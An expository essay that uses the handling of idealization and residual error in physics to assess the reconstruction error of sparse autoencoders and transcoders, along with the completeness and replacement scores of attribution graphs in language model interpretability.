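Luo and Chua require only that an idealized model be close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something more realistic, which can itself be idealized. Sommerfeld's model of the atom still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it was realistic enough to check Bohr's model against. The purpose, not taste, determines how close is close enough. For example, treating the sine of a small angle as equal to the angle gives an error that only some astronomical measurements can detect.

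They describe three procedures, beginning with correction within a model. Here the idealized version belongs to a family with adjustable quantities, and physicists can show that the realistic versions approach it as those quantities shrink. Bohr's atom is such a case, with the electron's speed relative to light as the quantity. The law for an ideal gas, $PV = nRT$, is another. The van der Waals equation

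$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

adds $a$ for the forces between molecules and $b$ for the space they take up. The corrections become negligible at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists know when to trust the simpler law.

When no adjustable quantity connects two models, researchers can look for the same feature in models built on different assumptions. The first exact descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved theorems that derived singularities without assuming symmetry. Their theorems define a singularity by paths that come to an end, whereas the older models had curvature that grows without limit, so researchers have to judge whether these are the same feature. Luo and Chua call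 the relation conceptual continuity. It is looser than a mathematical limit and can't be used to calculate the size of the error.

The remaining procedure is correction by measurement, in which researchers refine a model repeatedly and check whether the gap between prediction and observation narrows, over many refinements and in many settings. Refinements to Bohr's model of the atom narrowed this gap for some years. Then discrepancies appeared that no refinement could remove, and these were a major reason physicists abandoned the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory, even before Schrödinger's replaced it. The theory is still a usable first approximation for hydrogen.

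Luo and Chua also cite the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists later used to describe gases near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. In the 1960s it gave 5.20 for a quantity that experiments put at about 4.2, while older models gave 3. Its error was only slightly smaller than theirs, 1.0 against 1.2. The much stronger evidence for the model is that its agreement with experiment kept improving.

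McMullin might call this saving the appearances. Luo and Chua answer that a model rarely does this across many refinements and settings unless something about the world constrains the model. They also allow that a stricter reader may not count comparison with measurements as de-idealization, as long as the reader accepts it as a way of justifying a model.

### Residue as evidence

Correction by measurement works only if researchers keep a record of what the model gets wrong. In a treatise of 1831, the astronomer John Herschel made this into a general method of calculating the effects of all known causes, subtracting them from what is observed, and studying the "residual phenomenon" that remains. He thought that advanced science progresses chiefly in this way. John Stuart Mill, who according to Pence regularly cited the treatise, later included a method of residues among his rules for finding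 causes. Mill's rule is that once the effects of the known causes are subtracted, what remains is the effect of the remaining causes. The rule depends on effects adding up, because when two causes interact, subtraction can attribute to one an effect that both produced.

One of Herschel's examples was Encke's comet, which kept returning slightly earlier than calculations based on gravity alone predicted. He attributed this to a thin medium in space that resisted the comet's motion. Astronomers now think gas escaping from the comet causes the early returns instead. A residue shows that something is missing and how large its effect is, without identifying the cause.

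George Smith's *Closing the Loop* explains how astronomers traced residues to their causes during two centuries of work on Newton's theory of gravity. An orbit calculated from the theory describes how a planet would move if the only forces acting on it were those in the calculation. Smith calls such results Newtonian idealizations, meaning approximations that, according to the theory, would hold exactly in circumstances one can specify. If the theory is right, every systematic gap between the calculated and observed orbits has a physical source that the calculation left out. Astronomers therefore used the gaps mainly to look for further forces, and tested the theory by whether they could find them.

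By the mid-1840s Uranus was 120 arcseconds from its calculated position. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than that, so astronomers could see the pattern in this discrepancy only because they had already subtracted the pull of those two planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune. Smith insists that a proposed source must have effects beyond the discrepancy it was introduced to explain. Neptune was visible through a telescope and also disturbed Saturn.

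The source was occasionally a new planet, but more often a known detail whose importance astronomers had not recognized. For instance, the shapes and positions of Jupiter's and Saturn's orbits produce a fluctuation in the planets' motions that lasts nearly 900 years.

A residue can come from the method of calculation, as it did in the case of the Moon. Newton's calculation accounted for only half of the rate at which the farthest point of the Moon's orbit moves around the Earth. Newton seems to have considered the Earth's magnetism as the cause of the discrepancy, and Alexis-Claude Clairaut tried changing the law of gravity. Clairaut then discovered that the terms omitted from the calculation accounted for the other half.

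Smith contrasts Newtonian idealizations with curves that people fit to data. A gap between data and a fitted curve may come from a neglected cause or, equally, from the mathematical form of the curve. The contrast matters for error nodes because researchers fit transcoders to a model's activations.

Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, but the causes that astronomers had found by studying residues survived the change. Smith counts them as the most secure knowledge this research produced. An idealized theory can therefore be wrong and still lead people to real causes, provided they follow up its errors and check the causes independently.

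### Four conditions of control

Lawrence Sklar, whom Knuuttila and Morgan quote, calls an idealization controllable when theory can tell scientists "in what ways, and to what degree" their conclusions about the idealized model will differ from the behaviour of the real system. None of the authors discussed here gives a full list of what control requires. The following list is a synthesis of their demands:

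1. The modeller states the distortion.
2. The modeller can estimate its effect on the conclusion.
3. Reducing the distortion brings the model closer to its target.
4. The modeller knows the range in which the model holds.

Stating the distortion means saying what the model changes or leaves out. Bohr's stationary nucleus meets this condition, but an assumption implicit in the choice of equations may not. Knuuttila and Morgan warn that modellers often fail to notice such choices once they have made them.

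The estimate has to cover the conclusion as well as the model. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted effect. Control depends instead on what people know. A distortion is under control if people know how large its effect is, even if that effect is large, so a harmless distortion is not under control if nobody could have known it was harmless. A recorded residue helps, but one also has to know how the error affects whatever the conclusion is about. In the two-dimensional example above, that effect depended on the direction in which a feature read.

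The condition on reduction comes from McMullin and the defenders of improvability. Luo and Chua amend it so that the target of comparison need only be more realistic. The condition excludes corrections that improve the fit by construction. Ideally, a correction also improves the fit somewhere the modeller wasn't trying to fix, as when Neptune, proposed to explain the orbit of Uranus, also improved predictions of Saturn's motion.

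The range may be a span of time, as with the falling body, a set of physical conditions, as with the ideal gas, or a set of questions. Bohr's atom meets all four conditions when the question is hydrogen's energies to three figures. The same model, with the same distortions, fails when the question is the number of energy levels, unless Sommerfeld's correction is added. When we judge the replacement model, we will likewise have to specify which conclusions the judgment covers, and it will depend on what the model's errors contain and how they affect the output.

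## What the reconstruction error contains

The error can come from concepts that the dictionary lacks or from inaccuracies in the features it already has. A larger dictionary can supply missing concepts but won't necessarily make its features more accurate, so how far it can shrink the error depends partly on how much of the error comes from missing concepts. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and only some of it applies to transcoders.

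### Missing features, introduced error and dense structure

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an activation $x$ as a sum of features, few of them active at once, plus a dense part:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ its strength. The dense part covers whatever isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or features that the model represents nonlinearly. An SAE with room for $m$ features learns the $m$ most common ones, and learns them imperfectly, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting its reconstruction from $x$ leaves

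$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}}$$

If the average number of active features stays fixed, each ingredient should behave differently:

| Ingredient | As the dictionary grows | Is it a linear function of the activation? | A second dictionary trained on it |
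|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | shrinks | mostly | finds readable features |
| Introduced error | stays about the same | mostly not | finds little |
| Dense part | stays about the same | only if it has dimensions to itself | finds little |

Linearity helps to distinguish missing features from inaccurate reconstruction of the features the dictionary has. Suppose an activation is made of two perpendicular features, $x = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2$. If the dictionary lacks $y_2$, the error is $w_2 y_2$, which a fixed matrix can extract from $x$. If the dictionary has both features but its threshold removes $y_1$ whenever $w_1$ is below 1, the error is $w_1 y_1$ below the threshold and zero above it, and no matrix can reproduce that jump. The test isn't perfect, because some inaccuracies are linear. For example, an SAE that makes every activation 10% too weak has an error of $0.1x$.

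Introduced error can also involve concepts that the model used. When an SAE has a feature for a concept but leaves it inactive to satisfy the sparsity penalty, that feature's whole contribution falls into the middle term. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists this as one possible explanation for poor SAE performance, in which case researchers may have to accept more active features per token. The other explanations it lists are inadequate training, a dense part of the signal, and a mistake in the basic assumptions behind SAEs.

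### How much of the error is linear

Engels and colleagues measured the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error in published SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, used 150,000 of them to fit a matrix $B$ that predicts the error $e$ from the activation $x$, and tested it on the rest. They call $Bx$ the linear error and $e - Bx$ the nonlinear error.

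The linear error accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically for about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, since a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the original activations. If $B$ only corrected for this shrinkage, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

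In the middle layers studied most closely, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there were few SAEs to compare. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's error well.

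This pattern is consistent with a mixture of error sources. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so they expect some linear error to remain however large the dictionary gets. This expectation assumes that the trends continue beyond the dictionary sizes anyone had trained.

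They tested the interpretation by training a new SAE on each part of the error from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear error. The linear-error SAE's features also scored about five percentage points higher when a language model had to predict where each feature would be active from a written description of it. Both differences support the interpretation, but they are small. If the linear error were mainly a collection of ordinary missing features, we might expect an SAE trained on it to explain more than half of its variance.

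In another experiment, Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's feature directions and the number of active features the same, but chose the activations with gradient pursuit, a slower search procedure. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so poor choices of activations by the encoder probably explain little of that error. The feature directions may be wrong, too few features may be active, or some of the nonlinear error may be dense structure.

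The regression can't always separate dense structure from introduced error. In a synthetic test, Engels and colleagues treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations, so that they knew the true features, and added noise to imitate each kind of error. Their estimates correlated with the matching noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. When they built the synthetic activations from random directions instead, the method failed even with no noise. The method therefore depends on some structure in real features that nobody has specified.

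Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on an SAE's reconstruction, its predictions got worse, and adding back either part recovered performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear error may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest. The recovery from adding back the nonlinear error doesn't show that this error contains concepts of its own, because correcting a badly reconstructed feature would also improve predictions.

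Some distortions caused by sparse training don't appear in the error. *A is for Absorption* describes features that fail to fire where they should because a narrower feature has taken over their role. Suppose an SAE has features for "math" and "algebra". On a text about algebra, it can use one fewer active feature if "algebra" also writes the "math" direction. The reconstruction may be just as good as before, but a reader would conclude that the "math" feature was absent. Optimizing for sparsity causes this whenever the underlying concepts form a hierarchy.

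A low error doesn't determine which features a dictionary contains. In experiments with limited compute, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that the reconstruction could look fully trained while the feature directions did not match across random seeds. Two dictionaries with equal errors may therefore be missing different things.

### Do errors do more damage than random changes?

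In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported a result that seemed to be strong evidence against SAEs. Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. He measured the effect on next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and increases the more they differ. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions had 2.2 to 4.5 times the effect of the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

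Changing an activation's length to match the reconstruction, while keeping its direction, had almost no effect, so shortened activations did not cause the damage. The damage also varied between reconstructions. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each and found that many were about as harmful as the random points and many were far worse.

Gurnee recognized that the comparison itself was open to doubt. Suppose activations vary along only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the others. Half the squared length of a random change would typically fall in the ignored dimensions, whereas an SAE's error would lie mainly in the 500 that affect the model.

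Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the original gap and then changed the baseline. In one version, they moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. In another, they used the difference between two real activations. Both baselines avoid subtracting the activation under study, a step in earlier work that has a large effect of its own.

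Most of the gap disappeared against these baselines. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the covariance-matched changes had nearly the same average effect, though differences remained at other layers. So the errors are not unusually harmful on average compared with changes in directions along which activations normally vary. We can't tell from this what the errors contain, because missing features and incorrect strengths for known features would both lie in such directions.

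Lee and Heimersheim also tried end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that hardly affect the output. Moving an activation along their error directions changed the output little up to a distance of about 50, in a layer where two real activations are on average about 82 apart.

### Removing the error nodes

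Marks and colleagues tested the causal weight of errors by removing them from circuits for subject–verb agreement. They scored a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's preference for one verb form over the other, $m(C)$ is the preference when every node outside the circuit takes its average value over the dataset, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when all nodes do. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the model.

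Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. Those counts include error nodes, and a single error node can carry as much information as a whole activation vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance collapsed, and even large circuits didn't fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of ranking nodes.

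This difference likely arises because a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything the model has accumulated so far, so replacing its error with an average can destroy information from any earlier layer. The error of an MLP's SAE affects only what that MLP adds.

An AI Safety Camp team, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked more closely at the residual-stream errors in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They first found that the faithfulness score can take almost any value when the model barely prefers the correct verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, the invented values $m(M) = 0.5$, $m(\varnothing) = 0.4$ and $m(C) = 1.4$ give a faithfulness of 10.

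The team therefore kept only the prompts on which the model's preference for the correct verb exceeded 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others, a split that the mean doesn't show. The team doesn't claim that the original scores were wrong, since it selected nodes with an approximation that takes less compute than the one Marks and colleagues used.

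### Intermediate steps, or just a way to keep the model running?

The errors in this circuit form a long chain before layer 18, where a feature for plural subjects becomes important. The team proposed that the model builds this feature over several layers, with each layer adding one piece, an idea known as cross-layer superposition. The SAEs would detect the feature only when it was complete, so until then its pieces would be part of the error.

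To test this, the team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token of the prompt with their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values from an ordinary run. If the errors served only to build the plural-subject feature, restoring that feature alone should have brought faithfulness back to 1.

Restoring one feature wasn't enough, but restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through a few dozen ordinary features, which rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis but not a broader one. This result doesn't confirm that the errors hold unfinished pieces, because complete features that the SAEs failed to learn could influence the same later features.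 The team finds this alternative odd, since about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement.

Other results are hard to reconcile with either explanation. Replacing the errors in layers 11 to 18 with their averages reduced faithfulness to about 0.3, while removing them from a few neighbouring early layers had little effect. Other components often compensate when one is damaged, so a small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant. When the team set the errors to zero instead of their averages, which should disturb the model more, restoring features worked better. With 100 features restored, faithfulness reached 1.0 in layers as early as 16 to 19.

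A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, based on Engels and colleagues' split of the error into linear and nonlinear parts. If the damage comes from losing the nonlinear part, that part may only keep activations within the range that later layers can handle, and may contain no intermediate steps. Removing it would then make those layers malfunction. If the damage comes from losing the linear part, it is more plausible that the error contains real content. For example, some features might need several dimensions but contribute little to the activation's length, so an SAE would gain little by learning them.

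The reply was that swapping in error nodes from a prompt with the other kind of subject makes the model favour the other verb. A vector that only kept activations within range shouldn't have this effect. The commenter agreed that this weakens the objection, but both effects could occur together. The exchange ended with a suggestion to repeat the experiment separately on the linear and nonlinear errors, which would be a much better test than more ablations of the whole error.

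The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the error. One set of statements had the form "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", and the probes had to recover properties such as whether the statement was true. Probes on the error initially beat probes on the full residual stream. After the team switched to a more reliable fitting method, the full stream gave the best results, so the error's early advantage probably came from how the probes were first trained. The error contains readable information, but there is no sign that it holds this information in a purer form than the rest of the activation.

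### What carries over to transcoders

Like an SAE, a transcoder has a limited dictionary, a sparsity penalty and a threshold, so its error probably also contains missing features, introduced error and dense structure. The proportions may differ from those Engels and colleagues found.

Transcoders also face a difficulty that SAEs don't, because they have to reproduce a computation. Suppose an MLP writes a vector whose strength is the product of two input features. A transcoder feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so even if it writes in the right direction, its strength will often be wrong. Several features could approximate the product more closely, but activating them would increase the sparsity penalty.

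For a transcoder, the regression would also need to predict the error from the MLP's output instead of its input. When a transcoder lacks a feature of the output, the missing contribution is a linear function of that output and generally not of the input. The distinction doesn't arise for an SAE, because it reconstructs its own input.

The ablation results for MLP error nodes are the closest precedent for transcoders, which replace MLPs. They suggest that losing a transcoder's error should do less harm than losing a residual-stream SAE's error, although these losses compound across layers in the uncorrected replacement model.

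If the AI Safety Camp team is right about cross-layer superposition, cross-layer transcoders should capture some of what SAEs leave in the error, because a transcoder feature can write to many layers. This is an inference. The team tried to test the idea with a crosscoder, a related design that learns one dictionary for several layers at once, but too many of its features never became active.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence on transcoders. It builds attribution graphs from an MLP's own neurons and compares them with transcoder graphs by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. With all neurons included, the MLP graph scores 1.0 because there is no reconstruction error. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs restricted to the same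 number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. So the learned features of some transcoders reduce the influence of error nodes no more than the same number of neurons would.

Researchers could apply the linear split to error nodes, because an error node's edges are linear in its vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the error $(0.6, 0.6)$ contributed 0.9 to a feature that reads along $(1, 0.5)$. If the regression assigned $(0.6, 0)$ to the linear error and $(0, 0.6)$ to the nonlinear error, their edges would be 0.6 and 0.3. A researcher could then see whether the part of the error most likely to contain missing features influences the answer on that prompt.

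## How much of a graph runs through error nodes

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. When the transcoder runs without correction, its most likely next token differs from the original model's on half of the test prompts. These figures differ because the first measures the length of the error vectors, the second measures their share of the inputs along the paths to the output, and the third measures how often leaving them out changes the most likely token.

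### Size, influence and agreement

The reconstruction error is an average over layers. If it is a share of squared length, as the squared-error loss suggests, then 11.5% means the error vector is about a third as long as the output it belongs to, since $\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$, and the 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku means it is nearly half as long. Edges from error nodes grow with the length of the error, not its square, so they can be large even when the percentage is modest.

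Some of the gap between these two figures may come from how the dictionaries were trained, so the figures don't show that the larger model is twice as hard to reconstruct. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed as the dictionary grew. For Haiku, they raised it with the size of the dictionary, because otherwise more features became active. The Haiku transcoder also had to cover both pretraining and finetuning text.

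Token agreement is a harsher test than either of the other measures because errors compound through the uncorrected model and its attention patterns can drift. Unlike KL divergence, it is also all or nothing. If the original model gives one token a probability of 0.41 and another 0.39, a slight shift that reverses their order counts as a complete failure. The test prompts exclude tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so near-ties are probably more common among them than in ordinary text, and agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

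We need a graph's edges to determine how much of it runs through error nodes, because neither the size of the errors nor token agreement measures this.

### From edges to influence

The pruning step described earlier ranks nodes by their total influence on the output. The scores for whole graphs use the same calculation, which starts by turning each node's incoming edges into shares:

$$M_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

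Here $A_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. Each row of $M$ corresponds to a target and sums to one, except the rows for token and error nodes, which are all zeros because those nodes have no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values.

$M$ holds the direct shares. For paths with one node in between, multiply the two shares along each path and add up the results:

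$$(M^2)_{ts} = \sum_u M_{tu}\,M_{us}$$

In the same way, $M^k$ covers all paths with exactly $k$ edges. Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop and there is a longest one. If it has $K$ edges, then $M^{K+1} = 0$, and

$$(I - M)(I + M + M^2 + \cdots + M^K) = I - M^{K+1} = I$$

The sum in the right-hand bracket is therefore the inverse of $I - M$. Subtracting $I$, which stands for paths of length zero, leaves the influence matrix:

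$$B = M + M^2 + \cdots + M^K = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

A graph usually has several output nodes, one for each likely next token. A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in those nodes' rows of $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

$$r_s = \sum_o p_o\,B_{os}$$

where the weights $p_o$ sum to one.

A random walk gives a more intuitive reading of $r_s$. The walk starts at an output node and moves backwards, following each incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share. It can only stop at a node without inputs, which is either a token or an error node. A feature's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it, and the influence of a token or error node is the probability that the walk ends there. The influences of all the token and error nodes therefore add up to one.

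### Replacement and completeness

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} r_s}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} r_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} r_s} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} r_s$$

Ameisen and colleagues define the graph replacement score as the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by strength, that run through features rather than error nodes. Direct paths from a token to the output also count toward this fraction.

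The completeness score asks less. For each node that receives inputs, it takes the share that does not come directly from error nodes, then averages these shares:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\left(1 - \sum_{\text{errors } e} M_{te}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ of a feature is its influence $r_t$. The weight of an output node is its probability, as in the pruning code of Ameisen and colleagues.

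Completeness is defined as a fraction of input edges, so by that definition token and error nodes, which have no input edges, don't enter the average. A program that averaged over every node, and treated nodes without inputs as fully explained, would report a higher completeness for the same graph.

Take a graph with one token, one error node, one feature and one output. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from the error. The output gets 0.7 from the feature, 0.1 from the token and 0.2 from the error. Two paths lead from the token to the output:

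$$R = 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66$$

The error node's influence is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.34$, which makes up the rest. For completeness, the feature has weight 0.7 and the output has weight 1. Each gets 0.8 of its input from somewhere other than the error, so

$$C = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.7 + 1} = 0.80$$

If the program also included the token and the error node and gave each of them a value of 1, it would report 0.87.

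Replacement is lower than completeness here because the feature passes on some error of its own. The gap widens along a chain. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node:

| Steps from token to output | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

With an error share of $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, completeness stays at $1 - \varepsilon$ while replacement falls to $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A feature's own error share is therefore the relevant measure for explaining why that feature fired, but tracing an answer all the way back to the prompt requires the replacement score. That score tends to be low for long chains of reasoning, even if every step is well explained.

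### Scores for published graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT and the PLTs each had 10 million features in total. Their completeness was nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78), but replacement was 0.61 for the CLT and only 0.37 for the PLTs.

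The chain formula suggests that the CLT's advantage on this prompt comes mostly from shorter paths, which give error fewer places to enter. A chain with 20% error per step reaches 0.61 after about 2.2 steps, and one with 22% error per step reaches 0.37 after 4.0. Ameisen and colleagues measured similar average path lengths on a different prompt, the analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, with 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. This is only a rough check, because real graphs aren't simple chains and the prompts differ. If the original model does take the longer route, the CLT gets its better replacement score by representing the steps less accurately.

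Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 short passages. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change to the method, while adding features brought large but diminishing gains. They use the scores to track training progress and find prompts the method handles badly, not as targets to maximize. An average can hide such prompts, including an obfuscated request for malware where error nodes make up most of the graph.

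Scores for newer dictionaries are harder to compare. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features. Their program runs each feature on a handful of related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and groups features that respond to the same concepts into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, it sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. They compared the result with a graph on Neuronpedia in which a person had put 21 features into five groups.

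| Model and dictionary | Features included | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT | graph for the "telephone" prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, PLTs | graph for the "telephone" prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLT | 458, grouped by a program | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, public Neuronpedia graph | 21, grouped by a person | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The Gemma scores count features outside the groups as unexplained, so they mix the transcoder's errors with the researcher's omissions. A score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the transcoder failed on 70% of the computation. The two Gemma rows share a model and a prompt but may not share a dictionary, since Lindsey and colleagues report that the first release of circuit-tracer used PLTs for this model. We therefore can't attribute the 0.23 gap in replacement score to the grouping alone.

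Hanna and colleagues give neither error sizes nor graph scores for the dictionaries listed on circuit-tracer's page. Users of these dictionaries have to calculate the scores for their own prompts, which is advisable anyway because a single graph can score poorly even when the average is good.

### What pruning costs

Because deleted nodes count as error, pruning lowers the scores. The full set of figures that Ameisen and colleagues give for the "International Advanced Security Group" prompt shows how the cost rises:

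| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. This is expected, because the least influential nodes are removed first. Across their prompts, Ameisen and colleagues could usually cut the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of completeness.

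When Lindsey and colleagues calculate replacement scores, they count a deleted feature as error by adding its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Contributions of opposite sign can therefore cancel. If a feature contributes +0.3 to a target and the error node contributes −0.3, merging them gives zero, so deleting the feature would make the target look better explained. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but because it can happen, a score after pruning isn't a strict lower bound on the score before it.

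On long prompts, limited computing power can also lower a score. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build a graph outwards from the output, following the most influential nodes first, and treat any node they haven't reached as error. Part of the apparent error then comes from stopping the search before it has reached every node.

A graph can also be small because the transcoder is sparse. Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruned each graph by different amounts. For a given final size, they got the best graphs by training with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning moderately. To end up with 20 features per token, one would train for 100 to 200 and prune the rest. Unlike the sparsity set in training, which is the same for every prompt, pruning can be adapted to keep the features that matter for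 a particular output.

### Better reconstruction without better graphs

Within a single type of transcoder, shrinking the errors usually shrinks their influence too. Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated in this case, but the relationship changed when they changed the transcoder's design.

They tested several designs on GPT-2 Small, using 260 prompts. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, which meant giving the CLTs only a quarter as many features. PLTs were worse, but not dramatically so. They also tried adding a skip connection, a plain matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that carries the layer's input straight to the transcoder's output:

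$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to the skip connection's matrix, so the transcoder can use it to capture the linear part of the MLP without activating any features. The skip connection also lets a feature's output pass through later layers, much as in a CLT but with less compute.

On GPT-2, PLTs with skip connections had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better, and were generally somewhat worse except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connection carries earlier errors forward. Its input $x$ includes contributions from earlier error nodes as well as from earlier features and tokens, and its matrix transmits them all. If 30% of what it transmits to a later feature comes from earlier errors and the rest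 from features and tokens, the replacement score counts that 30% as error. The reconstruction measure counts the full amount as a success, because it brings $\hat{y}$ closer to $y$.

The result does not hold for every model. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections again gave a lower replacement score for a given reconstruction error. But they reduced the error enough to improve the graphs overall, though not to the level of CLTs. On GPT-2, they also helped one less compute-intensive variant of the CLT, in which features share the weights that write to each layer. Skip connections can therefore be useful, but their lower reconstruction error can't be taken as evidence of a better graph.

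End-to-end finetuning gave a similar result. Lindsey and colleagues inserted all the skip PLTs for GPT-2 into the model at once, without error correction, and trained them further to match the original model's next-token probabilities. They kept the reconstruction loss in the training objective.

| Measure | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0.33 | 0.20 |
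| Unexplained variance, average over layers | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

After finetuning, the uncorrected model came much closer to the original's output, the errors stayed about the same size, and the graphs got slightly worse. A drop of 0.018 in one set of transcoders is too small to show that finetuning harms graphs. The lack of any improvement is more informative, because the researchers had hoped that training on the output would make the error nodes less important. Finetuning may have trained the transcoders to make errors that cancel by the final layer, which would improve the output while individual error nodes still supplied as much input as before. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, and they mention that a heavier weight on reconstruction or another form of end-to-end training might work better.

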